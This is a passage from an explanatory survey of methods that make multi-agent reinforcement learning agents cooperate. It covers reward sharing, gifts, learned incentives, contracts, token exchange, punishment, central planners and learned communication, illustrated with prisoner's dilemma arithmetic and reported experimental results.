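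The mixed population with an average of 75° did best in Cleanup by a wide margin, and McKee and colleagues credit its diversity. But its average level of altruism could explain the result just as well, because they trained no uniform population at 75° for comparison. They trained both uniform and mixed populations only at an average of 45°, where the mixed ones did slightly better in both games, but the differences were well within the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations in Harvest, those with a wider spread had a somewhat higher median return when the average target was high. The researchers found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup.

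The targets changed behaviour in sensible ways. In Harvest, agents with higher angles more often left the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents. In Cleanup, they removed more waste and set off for the river while they could still see apples to pick.

### Learning or adjusting the weights

In all these methods, someone has to choose the weights. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior*, used a genetic algorithm for part of this job, optimising a neural network that shapes the agents' rewards. Evolution can easily recreate the original dilemma, because selection on individual returns favours selfish agents over their caring partners. Caring preferences therefore need protection, such as a selection rule that scores whole groups or pairs caring agents with each other.

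Other methods adjust the weights while the agents learn. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents LASE, in which each agent gives away part of its reward and decides separately how much each of the others gets. LASE resembles COMA, which estimates how an agent's own action changed the team's return, but a LASE agent estimates how its own return changed because of another agent's action. It compares its expected return after the action that agent j took with its average expected return over the actions j might have taken, weighted by their predicted probabilities. It then divides the difference by the range of possible returns, so that the gift is a proportion of its reward, and gives nothing if the result is negative.

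In the prisoner's dilemma, with the immediate reward standing in for the long-run return, suppose agent 1 cooperates and expects agent 2 to do so half the time. Agent 1 then expects to earn 1. If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 earns 2 and gives away (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 1/2 of it. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gives nothing. If agent 1 had expected cooperation nine times in ten, it would have given away only 1/10 of its reward. LASE rewards behaviour that is better than expected, so a reliable partner may receive less than one whose cooperation is unexpected.

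Two LASE agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma learned to cooperate about 93% of the time. In a four-agent game of Cleanup, one agent did all the cleaning and picked no apples, but received gifts from the other three. After gifts, rewards were more equal than among agents trained on the group's reward (equality of 0.80 versus 0.50), but the group-reward agents collected more in total.

Kim and Sycara keep the rewards unchanged but change how each agent learns from them. Each agent computes two gradients, which are directions in which to adjust its policy. One raises its own return and the other raises the group's average return. If the two point in broadly the same direction, the agent follows a weighted sum of them. If they conflict, it starts from the gradient of whichever return is currently lower and removes the part that would reduce the other return. Suppose an agent's return is below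 the group's average, its own gradient is (1, 0), and the group's is (−1, 1). The adjusted direction is then (0.5, 0.5), and a small step that way raises the agent's own return and leaves the group's average unchanged.

This method needs a policy change that raises one return without lowering the other, and the one-round prisoner's dilemma has none. The policy there is a single probability of cooperating. Raising it helps the group but lowers the agent's own reward, so the adjustment cancels out and the policy stays the same. Richer games allow more such changes. In Cleanup, the method matched the average return of training on the group's reward, and the Gini coefficient, where 0 means perfect equality, fell from 0.56 to 0.22. But a plain weighted sum of the two gradients reached 0.27, so most of the gain in equality came simply from combining the objectives. The designer must still choose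 how to weight the gradients when they do not conflict. Kim and Sycara gave the group's gradient a weight of 0.7 in Cleanup and 0.8 in Harvest.

### Exploitation and the owner's choice

Agents that care about others can be exploited. As with a shared reward, an owner who alone chooses w = 0.4 gets 0, while the owner of the selfish agent gets 3. If both choose w = 0.4, they get 2 each, and if both choose selfish agents, they get 1 each. These are the payoffs of the original prisoner's dilemma, so reward mixing only moves the dilemma from the agents to their owners. Willis and colleagues similarly warn that self-interested agents may have no rational reason to adopt such preferences.

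The objection has less force against guilt. A guilty agent with β = 1/2 and no envy defects once it learns that its partner defects:

| Reward of agent 1 | Earns against an identical agent | Earns against a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed, w = 0.4 | 2 | 0 |
| Guilt, β = 0.5 | 2 or 1 | 1 |

Once learning has settled, an owner who chooses guilt over selfishness does no worse in either column of the matrix and may do better in the first. The agent can still lose reward while it is learning what its partner does, and two guilty agents reach the payoff of 2 only if they begin with enough trust. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because guilt produced cooperation only when the whole group had it. That result fits the matrix, but it does not show exploitation, since the guilty agents in mixed groups may have stopped cleaning. Envy works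 when only one agent in five has it, but that agent loses reward by fining others while everyone shares the orchard it protects, so its owner has reason to wait for another owner to supply an envious agent.

In a Stag Hunt, a caring agent can be worth having for purely selfish reasons. Take the version from the opening section, where mutual cooperation pays 4. An agent with weight w on its partner should hunt the stag when the partner does so with probability

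p > (1 − 3w)/2.

A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks the chance that its partner will hunt is above 1/2. For an agent that puts weight w = 0.2 on its partner's reward, the chance need only be above 0.2. Above w = 1/3, the agent hunts whatever it expects its partner to do. A selfish partner that learns this also does best to hunt, so both earn 4 when they might otherwise have been stuck at 1. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proves that a high enough weight in either agent has this effect in any two-player game of this type. In the paper's experiments with pairs of learners, having one agent with w = 1/2 helped almost as much as having two.

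The effect weakened in groups of five. A caring agent at the centre of a star-shaped network, where everyone else played only with it, often brought the whole group to the better equilibrium, but one agent had little influence when everyone played with everyone. In a game where the lowest effort by any member determined the group's reward, even five caring agents coordinated poorly. An agent that works harder in that game benefits nobody unless the rest do too, so caring about them gives it no reason to start. Peysakhovich and Lerer also note that an owner is better off with a selfish agent if the partner doesn't adapt, and that a partner in a true social dilemma may exploit a caring agent.

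Conditional generosity offers some protection against exploitation, even in a social dilemma. Kong and colleagues placed either a LASE agent or an agent trained on the group's reward among three selfish learners in Cleanup. Both raised the group's total reward to a similar level, while four selfish learners earned almost nothing. The group-reward agent cleaned the river alone and earned nothing. The LASE agent's gifts led one selfish learner to clean, which left the LASE agent free to pick apples. When it faced agents with fixed behaviour, it gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that never did. This is good evidence that an agent can care about others without sacrificing itself, though it comes from one small game, and the selfish learners were not trying to attract gifts without earning them.

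Owners can also sign an agreement that commits both to transfers just above the threshold. Each then earns 2 instead of 1, so both have a reason to sign if somebody enforces the agreement.

Most social preferences require an agent to know what the others earn, which is a problem when agents have separate owners. In Hughes and colleagues' games, every agent could see everyone's running total, but a rival owner could hide or exaggerate this figure. Suppose agent 1 has w = 1/4, too little to make it cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. If agent 2 reports double its true rewards, mutual cooperation appears to give agent 2 a reward of 4 instead of 2, and agent 1's threshold falls from 1/3 to 1/5. Agent 1 now cooperates while agent 2 defects, which raises agent 2's true reward from 1 to 3. Agents that give each other part of their actual rewards are harder to fool in this way, because no agent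 can hand over reward that it does not have.

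## Agents that pay, punish or sign contracts with one another

With a shared reward or a social preference, a designer decides before training how much each agent will value what the others receive. Agents can also change one another's rewards during play. In Cleanup, an agent that wants apples can make a side payment (a transfer of its own reward) to another agent for cleaning the river, punish one that never cleans by reducing its reward, or offer a contract. Each agent still maximises its own reward, which suits agents with separate owners. But an agent gives up some reward when it makes a side payment or punishes another, so a selfish agent needs a reason to do either.

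### Gifts

Lupu and Precup proposed a simple scheme in 2020 that adds an action with which an agent can reward others. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, analysed the zero-sum version, in which the giver loses exactly what the others gain. If agent i earns μ_i in a game with N agents and gives away g_i, which the others share equally, it ends with

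μ_i − g_i + (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} g_j.

In a one-shot game, all agents choose their actions and gifts at the same time, so g_i can't affect μ_i or the gifts that agent i receives. Cutting g_i to zero therefore raises the agent's reward by g_i, whatever the others do. Every positive gift is strictly dominated, so the game keeps its original equilibria, with no gifts, and two agents in the prisoner's dilemma still end at (1, 1).

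When a game has several equilibria, gifts can still affect which one learners reach. In Wang and colleagues' Stag Hunt, the reward is 2 each for hunting together, 1 for foraging and −6 for hunting alone. Hunting is better only if the partner hunts with probability above 7/8, so two learners that each hunt 80% of the time drift towards foraging. Adding gifts of 10 let learners reach mutual hunting from a larger set of starting policies.

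Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a gift reduces the risk of hunting. But in a single round, an agent receives the gift whether it hunts or forages, so the gift doesn't change which action is better on average. The learning rule they analysed suggests another explanation. It raises an agent's preference for an action at the rate

π(a) × (u(a) − ū),

where π(a) is how often the agent takes action a, u(a) is what the action earns on average, and ū is the agent's average over all its actions. Gifts lower ū, so hunting and foraging without a gift both look better than average, and the rule reinforces whichever the agent already does more. Suppose both agents hunt 80% of the time and give half the time. Each then hunts without giving 40% of the time and forages without giving 10% of the time. This effect pushes the preference for hunting over foraging up by 0.5 × 10 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 1.5,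 while the risk of hunting alone pulls it down by only about 0.1. By the time the agents have stopped giving, they hunt often enough to continue. Agents that mostly forage get a push towards foraging instead, but they were heading there anyway.

Wang and colleagues also trained Q-learners with neural networks, 1,024 times per game:

| Reward for hunting alone | Both hunt, without gifts | Both hunt, with gifts |
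|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| −6 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −2 | 25.4% | 22.0% |

Gifts helped when the risk was high, but about four in five pairs still ended up foraging. In the mildest game, gifts were slightly harmful, perhaps because the extra actions made exploration harder. Gifts also helped less in larger groups, and with four players the success rate rose only from 5.1% to 7.4%.

### Learning what to pay for

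A payment is more useful if it depends on what the recipient does. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles to discover this, because the recipient changes its behaviour only after many updates, usually in later episodes, and the giver's learning rule doesn't connect that change with the payment. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, designed an agent, LIO, that calculates the connection. Besides its policy, a LIO agent has an incentive function, a neural network that takes in its observation and the others' actions and outputs a reward for each of them. Training repeats four steps:

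1. The agents play an episode, and each recipient adds the incentives to its own reward.
2. Each recipient j updates its policy parameters from θ_j to θ_j′, using this total.
3. The agents play a new episode with the updated policies.
4. Each giver i adjusts the parameters η_i of its incentive function to raise its own return J_i in the new episode, minus a penalty for what it gave in the first.

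The giver works out the effect on its return by following the gradient through the recipients' updates:

∂J_i/∂η_i = Σ_{j≠i} (∂θ_j′/∂η_i) × (∂J_i/∂θ_j′).

The first factor is how the incentive changes what the recipient learns, and the second is how that change affects the giver.

Suppose agent 1 in the prisoner's dilemma gives agent 2 an incentive of η_C for cooperating and η_D for defecting. Agent 2 then gets η_C − η_D − 1 more reward from cooperating than from defecting, so its probability of cooperating changes by β(η_C − η_D − 1), where β is its learning rate. Agent 2's cooperation is worth 2 to agent 1, whatever agent 1 does itself, so agent 1's gradient is +2β for η_C and −2β for η_D. Agent 1 therefore raises η_C and lowers η_D until cooperation is worthwhile for agent 2. Yang and colleagues proved in this way that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation. The proof doesn't subtract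 incentives from the giver's reward, but agent 1 would still benefit if it did, because it would give up slightly more than 1 to gain 2.

One test of LIO used a game called Escape Room. An agent earns 10 for leaving through a door and loses 1 for pulling a lever, and the door opens only while enough other agents are pulling the lever. The best possible combined reward is 9 with two agents and 8 with three. Across 20 runs, LIO agents came close to both figures. Ordinary learners ended with negative totals, and learners with a simple "give reward" action succeeded only in some runs.

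In a two-agent version of Cleanup, over five runs, LIO agents collected more than inequity-averse agents and came close to a central controller trained on the joint reward. One agent cleaned while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The picker also learned to give more reward for successful cleaning than for cleaning shots that missed the waste. Late in training it stopped distinguishing between the two, probably because its partner no longer missed.

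When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent paid the other to cooperate and then defected. Nobody paid the LIO agent to cooperate, so it still earned 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Excluding payments, the pair earned 3 in total, instead of the 4 they would have earned if both had cooperated. If the payments had come out of the LIO agent's own reward, a payment of 1.1 would have left it with 1.9 and its partner with 1.1, and both would still have done better than if both had defected.

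The recipient of incentives fared worse in a one-sided Escape Room. The LIO agent could stop offsetting the penalty for pulling the lever once its partner was in the habit of pulling it, because the partner by then explored too little to discover that staying still would earn it more. The partner's average reward, including incentives, was below the 0 it would have earned by doing nothing.

LIO is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what others learn. The best-known method is LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. A LOLA agent chooses its policy to maximise its return after the opponent's next update, and influences that update only through its actions. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma it has no influence, because the opponent gains 1 by defecting whatever the LOLA agent does.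 In the repeated game it can make cooperation worthwhile by cooperating in return, and pairs of LOLA agents do learn to cooperate. But Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, point out that LOLA agents shape others for their own advantage, which doesn't always promote cooperation.

Later versions of LOLA address some of its weaknesses. Guresti, Vanlioglu and Ure (2023), in *IQ-Flow*, describe SOS, which corrects a tendency in LOLA known as arrogant behaviour. Another successor, POLA-DiCE, has been tested in the Coin Game, where an agent gains 1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that agent loses 2. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, report that POLA-DiCE agents kept to their own coins more than LOLA or LIO agents did. They took the LOLA and POLA-DiCE figures from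 earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

### Contracts

Gifts fail in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma because an agent always does better by keeping its reward. A contract removes that choice because agents accept it in advance and somebody enforces it. For example, two agents could agree that anyone who defects must pay the other f. If both defect, the payments cancel.

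| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 2, 2 | f, 3 − f |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 3 − f, f | 1, 1 |

Cooperation is the better choice against a cooperator when 2 > 3 − f, and against a defector when f > 1. The first condition also simplifies to f > 1, so any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant. With f = 1.5, a lone defector and the cooperator it exploits both get 1.5. Signing gives each agent 2 instead of 1, as an agreement to share rewards does, so both prefer to sign.

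Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, extended this idea to games with many steps. One agent proposes a contract, and every other agent can veto it. Under an accepted contract the agents remain free to take any action, but the contract moves reward between them depending on what they do. It can also include a fee for signing. Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the agents can observe the whole state of the game and have a rich enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the collective return. (In such an equilibrium, every agent's strategy is a best reply from any point in the game onwards, which rules out empty threats.)

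The proposer wants the group's total to be as large as possible because it keeps everything above what the others would have earned without a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 2 gets 1 if it rejects the contract, so it will accept only if it expects at least 1. The two agents earn the highest total, 4, when both cooperate, so agent 1 can get at most 4 − 1 = 3. It can get this by combining the payment of 1.5 for defecting with a signing fee of 1 from agent 2.

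The same argument shows that the outcome can be very unfair, since agent 2 is no better off than under mutual defection. Limiting the size of payments would make contracts fairer, but might also prevent some that the group needs. The theorem may not hold if several agents can propose contracts, because one agent may steer the game towards a state that strengthens its bargaining position before another makes a proposal.

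Christoffersen and colleagues tested contracts in five games with two, four and eight agents, running each setting five times. Each contract had one adjustable number. In Cleanup, it was a payment of up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed. In Harvest, it was a charge of up to 10 for eating an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. In the prisoner's dilemma, which used the matrix above for two agents, contracts led to full cooperation in groups of every size, while gifting and selfish learning led to defection.

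Cleanup with four or eight agents was harder. An agent can't tell a good contract from a bad one until all the agents have learned how to behave under it, so they often settled early on poor terms. To fix this, the agents spent the first nine tenths of training under randomly chosen contracts. They then stopped changing their behaviour in the game and learned only which contracts to propose and accept. With this change, contracts matched or beat a central controller in nearly every setting of the three more complex games. However, the controller is a weak baseline in large groups, because the number of joint actions it must choose from grows exponentially with the number of agents.

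One of these games involved an ambulance stuck behind slower cars. Each step of delay reduced the ambulance's reward by 100 and each car's by 1. No car would promise to give way without compensation, so an agreement that only fixed actions would have failed. The ambulance could instead offer the cars a subsidy for staying behind it.

In all these tests, people decided in advance which behaviour a contract could reward or penalise. For example, the agents chose the size of the penalty for overharvesting but didn't have to discover that eating isolated apples was the problem.

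### Tokens and changing rewards

Agents can also reward one another through a fixed exchange of messages, without learning whom to reward or negotiating terms. *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Phan, Sommer and colleagues, describes one such protocol, called MATE. At each step, an agent uses its latest reward and its estimate of future rewards to check whether it is doing at least as well as expected. If so, it sends each neighbour a token worth x. The neighbour adds the token to its own reward and makes the same check, then replies with +x if it is satisfied and −x if it isn't. Each agent then adds the largest token and the lowest reply it received to its own reward, so a defector that sends its victim a token gets a penalty back if the victim is still dissatisfied.

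Altmann and colleagues worked out the resulting payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma. With the matrix used here and a token worth x, two cooperators get 2 + 2x each, a lone defector gets 3 − x, its victim gets x, and two defectors get 1 each. Cooperation is better against a cooperator when x > 1/3 and against a defector when x > 1, so it dominates when x > 1.

Phan and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times. In Harvest with 12 agents, the other methods improved at first, then declined as agents began to remove rivals from play and take the apples. MATE stayed stable, and in this game it also withstood the loss of up to 40% of messages. The right token size depended on the game. In a four-agent Coin Game, only a token size of x = 1 worked well. With larger tokens, one agent often "bribed" the others to move away and took the coins itself. In Harvest, very large tokens made it more profitable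 for agents to stand together exchanging tokens than to pick apples.

Unlike a side payment, a token creates new reward for the recipient without taking any from the sender, so an agent can cheat by sending a token worth more than 1 and ignoring the negative reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the cheater can then defect without a penalty while its victim learns to keep cooperating for the token, even though the victim's real earnings are 0. Phan and colleagues tested this type of cheating among four agents in the Coin Game. The group cooperated less than when all agents followed the rules, but more than ordinary learners did.

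A fixed token also stops working if the game's rewards change. If every payoff in the matrix becomes ten times as large, the token must be worth more than 10. Altmann and colleagues designed DRIVE to avoid this problem by basing the exchange on differences in reward. An agent that is doing at least as well as expected reports its latest reward to its neighbours. A neighbour replies with

Δ = its own recent average reward − the reported reward.

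The first agent adds Δ to its reward and the neighbour subtracts it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector reports a reward of 3, and its victim, which has been earning 0, replies with Δ = −3. This swaps their payoffs, leaving the defector with 0 and the victim with 3. Cooperation now dominates because it earns 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator and 3 instead of 1 against a defector. It still dominates if all the payoffs are multiplied by the same positive number or shifted by the same amount.

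In 20 runs of each game, DRIVE kept agents cooperating while rewards grew steadily, decayed or rose in steps. When rewards oscillated, cooperation dipped as rewards neared zero and then recovered. MATE mostly deteriorated under these changes and sometimes did worse than ordinary learning. LIO withstood them in the four-agent Coin Game but not elsewhere. With constant rewards, DRIVE had little advantage over MATE, which did slightly better in Harvest.

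DRIVE relies on honest reports. If both agents cooperate and one claims an average of 0 instead of 2, its reply takes 2 from its partner, so the agent that lied ends with 4 and its partner with 0. A defector can also avoid the penalty by not reporting its reward, as long as its victim sends no report either. Altmann and colleagues argue that silence brings no stable advantage, but they acknowledge that false replies are a weakness.

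### Punishment that adapts

A fine can replace a payment. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation dominates if a defector expects to lose more than 1. But punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff and can't undo the defection, so in a single round it is dominated for the same reason that giving a gift is. Over many rounds, each agent would still prefer to leave the punishing to others.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by giving each agent a rule for punishing others. The punishing agent trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would most reduce the punishing agent's reward. It treats an action as defection if the network assigns it a higher probability than a uniform guess would, and it fines more harmful actions more heavily. It then tracks whether the other agent defects less after being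 punished. The probability of punishing is 1 minus the fraction of past periods in which punishment failed, so an agent whose fines failed in six periods out of ten punishes 40% of the time.

A fine must be large enough to make free-riding worse than contributing. In a public goods game with five players and a growth factor of 3, a player who contributes one unit gets back 0.6, so keeping it gains 0.4. If each of the other four players fines a free-rider δ, contributing is better when 4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the agents needed a fine of 0.3 to cooperate fully at every cost of punishing tested. A fine of 0.2 was enough only when the cost of punishing was low.

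The method also worked in four larger games, with five runs of each. In a foraging game with 12 agents, it was the only method that stopped some agents from eating berries whose harvest permanently damaged the supply. The reported scores count only rewards from the game, not fines or the cost of imposing them. Replacing the trained network with a random one cut the Coin Game score from 24.6 to 0.01, so punishment was useful only when it targeted the right actions.

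Adapting the probability of punishment made almost no difference when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. It mattered against opponents that always defected, because agents without it kept paying to impose fines that had no effect. But an opponent that ignores fines for long enough may escape most further punishment. The network also identifies what harms the punisher, which may not harm the group, so the method could penalise an agent for competing fairly.

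### A central planner

A central planner can set payments and fines for everyone instead of leaving them to the agents. Baumann and colleagues designed a planner that, like LIO, calculates how its incentives will change each agent's next update, but adjusts them to raise the collective return rather than its own. They tested it on a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each and a lone defector gets 4, with the other payoffs as before.

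With the planner, the probability of mutual cooperation reached 98.7%, compared with a final average of 0.004% over ten runs without it. The planner began by rewarding cooperation. Once defection was rare, it switched to fining defectors, which by then cost less because it seldom had to fine anyone. The total amount it handed out per round fell towards zero.

When Baumann and colleagues switched the planner off and let the agents continue learning, mutual cooperation fell to 0.48% in the prisoner's dilemma but stayed at 99.6% in Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in Stag Hunt, so agents need help only to reach it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the threat of a fine has to remain, even if the planner rarely uses it.

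A planner that can only move reward between agents is weaker, because it can't reward both agents for cooperating or punish both for defecting. With this restriction, cooperation still reached 91.4% in the prisoner's dilemma, but it averaged 69.2% in Stag Hunt, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points. Seven successful runs and three failures would produce that spread.

This planner needs to know the agents' policies and how they learn, or estimate both. Guresti and colleagues' IQ-Flow instead learns from records of the agents' actions and rewards. It looks for incentives that give each agent the most reward for cooperating, however that agent learns. In a two-agent version of Cleanup, it did better than an earlier planner based on LIO. Agents trained with incentives IQ-Flow had already learned also did better than agents with a shared reward.

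### Observation and enforcement

Most of these methods depend on information about other agents, and most need a way to make payments or penalties count:

| Method | What must be observable | What must be enforceable |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Nothing about the other agents | The transfer of reward |
| LIO | The recipients' actions, and their observations and rewards if the giver has to model their learning | Recipients must accept incentives as reward |
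| LOLA | The opponent's policy, or enough of its behaviour to estimate it | Nothing beyond the game's own rules |
| Contracts | Who broke the agreed pattern, from actions or their effects | Payments for as long as the contract lasts |
| MATE | Each agent's own reward and its neighbours' messages | Agents must count negative replies |
| DRIVE | Neighbours' true rewards | Honest reports and the resulting adjustments |
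| Adaptive punishment | The actions of agents within view | Fines on the target |
| Central planner | All agents' actions, and either their learning or their rewards | Rewards and fines for every agent |

If one owner controls all the agents, enforcement is easy, because the owner can build the incentives into their training. Separate owners have to trust one another's software or give a third party the power to transfer something of real value. In principle, contracts suit separate owners best, because each can compare signing with not signing and refuse a bad deal. But a contract can make an agent pay for damage only if someone can trace the damage to that agent. For example, in Cleanup, a contract that pays for each piece of waste removed requires a reliable record of who removed it.

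## Learned communication among agents with the same goal

Agents with a shared reward don't have the conflicting goals that payments and contracts help with, but each may see only part of the situation and not know what the others will do. A message is useful only if it changes what an agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma with a shared reward, messages add nothing, because each agent already does best by cooperating, whatever the other does. In the three-agent game where the team does best with exactly two workers, a message is useful if it names which two should work.

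To communicate, agents need a protocol, which is a shared mapping between messages and their meanings. A designer can supply one, or the agents can develop their own by trial and error, with reward as their only feedback.

### How a message gets its meaning

The smallest example is a signalling game with two equally likely states, A and B. One agent, the sender, sees the state and sends message 0 or 1. The other, the listener, sees only the message and chooses action a or b. Both get a reward of 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise. The messages have no meaning at the start.

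Two numbers describe the agents' behaviour:

S = P(message 1 in state A) − P(message 1 in state B)

L = P(action a after message 1) − P(action a after message 0)

S measures how much the message depends on the state, and L how much the action depends on the message. The average reward is then

R = 1/2 + SL/2.

| | S | L | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents use 1 for state A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
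| Both agents use 1 for state B | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| The agents use opposite meanings | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Babbling | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first two rows are perfect protocols and equally good. In babbling, the sender's messages are unrelated to the state (S = 0) and the listener ignores them (L = 0). This is also a Nash equilibrium, because the reward is 1/2 whenever S = 0 or L = 0, so neither agent can raise it by changing its behavior alone.

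Independent learners usually start close to babbling, where they have almost nothing to learn from. If L = 0.1, a sender in state A earns 0.1 more on average from message 1 than from message 0. Because each reward is either 0 or 1, the sender has to try each message about 200 times to distinguish that gap from chance. If L = 0.01, it has to try each about 20,000 times, and by then the listener's habits may have changed.

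When the states are equally likely, patient learners can still drift out of babbling, because small chance values of S and L reinforce each other if they have the same sign. Babbling is harder to escape when one state is more common. Suppose state A occurs 80% of the time, so a listener that always chooses a earns 0.8 on average. Suppose also that the sender has begun to send message 0 more often in state B (60% of the time) than in state A (40%). When message 0 arrives, the state is still A with probability 0.32/(0.32 + 0.12), or 73%, so the listener does best to keep choosing a. The sender's messages then don't affect the reward, so it has no incentive to make them clearer.

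### RIAL, DIAL and CommNet

*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) compared two ways for neural networks with a shared reward to develop a communication protocol. The simpler one, RIAL (reinforced inter-agent learning), treats a message as one more action. Each agent's Q-network estimates the value of every ordinary action and, separately, of every message, and the agent usually picks the action and the message with the highest values. The agent's only feedback on a message is the reward that follows, so RIAL has the problem described above.

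DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning) connects the agents' networks during training. The sender transmits a real number instead of a 0 or 1, and the listener's errors flow back through the channel to the sender. Suppose the state is A and the listener chooses action a, predicting a reward of 0.5. The actual reward is 1, so the prediction was too low. Tracing the error back through the listener's network shows whether a slightly higher or lower message would have raised the prediction, and training adjusts the sender to shift its message in that direction. The sender gets this feedback after every trial, without comparing the average rewards of different messages.

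After training, DIAL agents convert each message from a number to a single bit, sending 1 if the number is positive and 0 otherwise. To prepare them for this, Foerster and colleagues added noise to the channel during training. The noise could easily change the sign of a number near zero, so the agents learned to send large positive or large negative numbers. The noise was essential for good performance.

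One test was a riddle about prisoners who visit a room one at a time, in random order. Each visitor sees a light switch and can change it, and any visitor can announce that everybody has been there. The group receives a reward of 1 if the announcement is right and −1 if it is wrong. With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both learned the best policy within 5,000 episodes. In one solution, the switch recorded whether one or two prisoners had visited so far. With four prisoners, RIAL agents with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate, while DIAL agents that shared one network did best.

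In another test, each of two agents saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after four one-bit messages. Four bits allow sixteen codes, enough for ten digits. DIAL agents with a shared network developed a binary code and reached the best possible performance, but RIAL agents failed to learn.

CommNet, which Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus introduced the same year, keeps the channel continuous even after training. Each agent's network computes a vector of internal values h, and agent i receives the average of the others' vectors,

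c_i = (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} h_j,

before it computes its next vector or acts. In one test, five agents drawn from a pool of 500 each chose one of five levers, knowing only their own identity number. The reward was the fraction of levers that somebody pulled. Random choice would give 0.67 on average. Agents without a channel scored 0.59 and CommNet agents 0.94.

DIAL and CommNet need access to every agent's network during training, so they suit systems where one owner controls all the agents. They also assume that the agents have common interests. DIAL, for example, trains the sender to make the listener's predictions more accurate, which would work against a sender that could gain by misleading the listener.

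### Getting out of babbling

Passing gradients through the channel is one remedy for babbling. Another is having the agents share a network, since agents with the same parameters don't have to learn matching behavior separately. Foerster and colleagues found that sharing was crucial in the digit games, even for DIAL.

Designers can also reward communication directly. Eccles and colleagues (2019) added one training term that favours messages that depend on what the sender sees, and another that favours actions that depend on the message received. In the two-state game, these terms push S and L away from zero. Once L is 0.5, for example, the sender needs only about eight tries of each message to notice the difference, and the ordinary reward can then make the two meanings match. Jaques and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for influencing what others do. But agents can earn all such bonuses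 by sending or reacting to messages that don't help the team.

In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model designs the messages before the agents train, so the agents don't have to search for a protocol. These agents did better than agents trained in the same way with other message designs.

### Testing whether messages matter

A sender's messages can look meaningful even when the listener ignores them. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, where those messages affect another agent. In the two-state game, if the sender is perfect but the listener ignores it, S = 1 and L = 0, and the average reward is still 1/2.

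Lowe and colleagues found this pattern in pairs of agents playing games with randomly drawn payoffs, where the agents' interests partly agreed. Each agent could send a message without penalty before acting. The researchers measured how much a message revealed about the sender's next action, with zero meaning it revealed nothing. The average score was 0.202 in games with two actions. When they replaced every message with a random one before it reached the listener, so that the messages could not be useful, the average was still 0.198.

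This happened because each agent used the same internal layers to choose its action and its message. These layers grouped situations by the action each one called for, so the message reflected the action even when the message part of the network was not trained. When Lowe and colleagues gave messages a separate network, the score fell to 0.028.

To measure listening, the researchers changed only the message and recorded how much the listener's choice of action shifted. The message had practically no effect in 89% of games with two actions and in 99.9% of games with eight. The listener could already see both agents' payoffs, which alone predicted the sender's action almost as well as the payoffs and message together.

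Deleting the messages from trained agents is a less reliable test, because a neural network can fail on unfamiliar input even if the messages contained nothing useful. A better control replaces each message with a realistic but irrelevant one. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) does this with language models, giving the listener a helper's message about a different question. The irrelevant messages changed some answers, though fewer than the real ones did. The real messages led to more correct answers than the irrelevant ones in six of seven comparisons, by 1 to 30 questions. In the seventh, the irrelevant messages did slightly better. A changed answer therefore shows that the listener reacted to a message, but not that it learned anything from it.

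### Language models working on shared code

LLM agents start with a shared protocol because they have learned human languages, but they still have to decide what to tell each other. Shared software projects are a good test of this, because two correct pieces of code can fail when combined.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents 652 tasks in which two agents each add a feature to the same program. The agents work on separate copies and can message each other at any time. The features are compatible but usually involve overlapping code. A pair succeeds if the merged program passes the tests for both features. With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two models from 2025, pairs succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features.

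The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messaging significantly reduced conflicting edits for four of the five models tested, compared with pairs that had no channel, but did not significantly change any model's success rate. The agents had learned to avoid conflicting edits but not to make their designs compatible. For example, one pair successfully divided up the lines of code but never discussed which parameter values to use, and the combined program failed.

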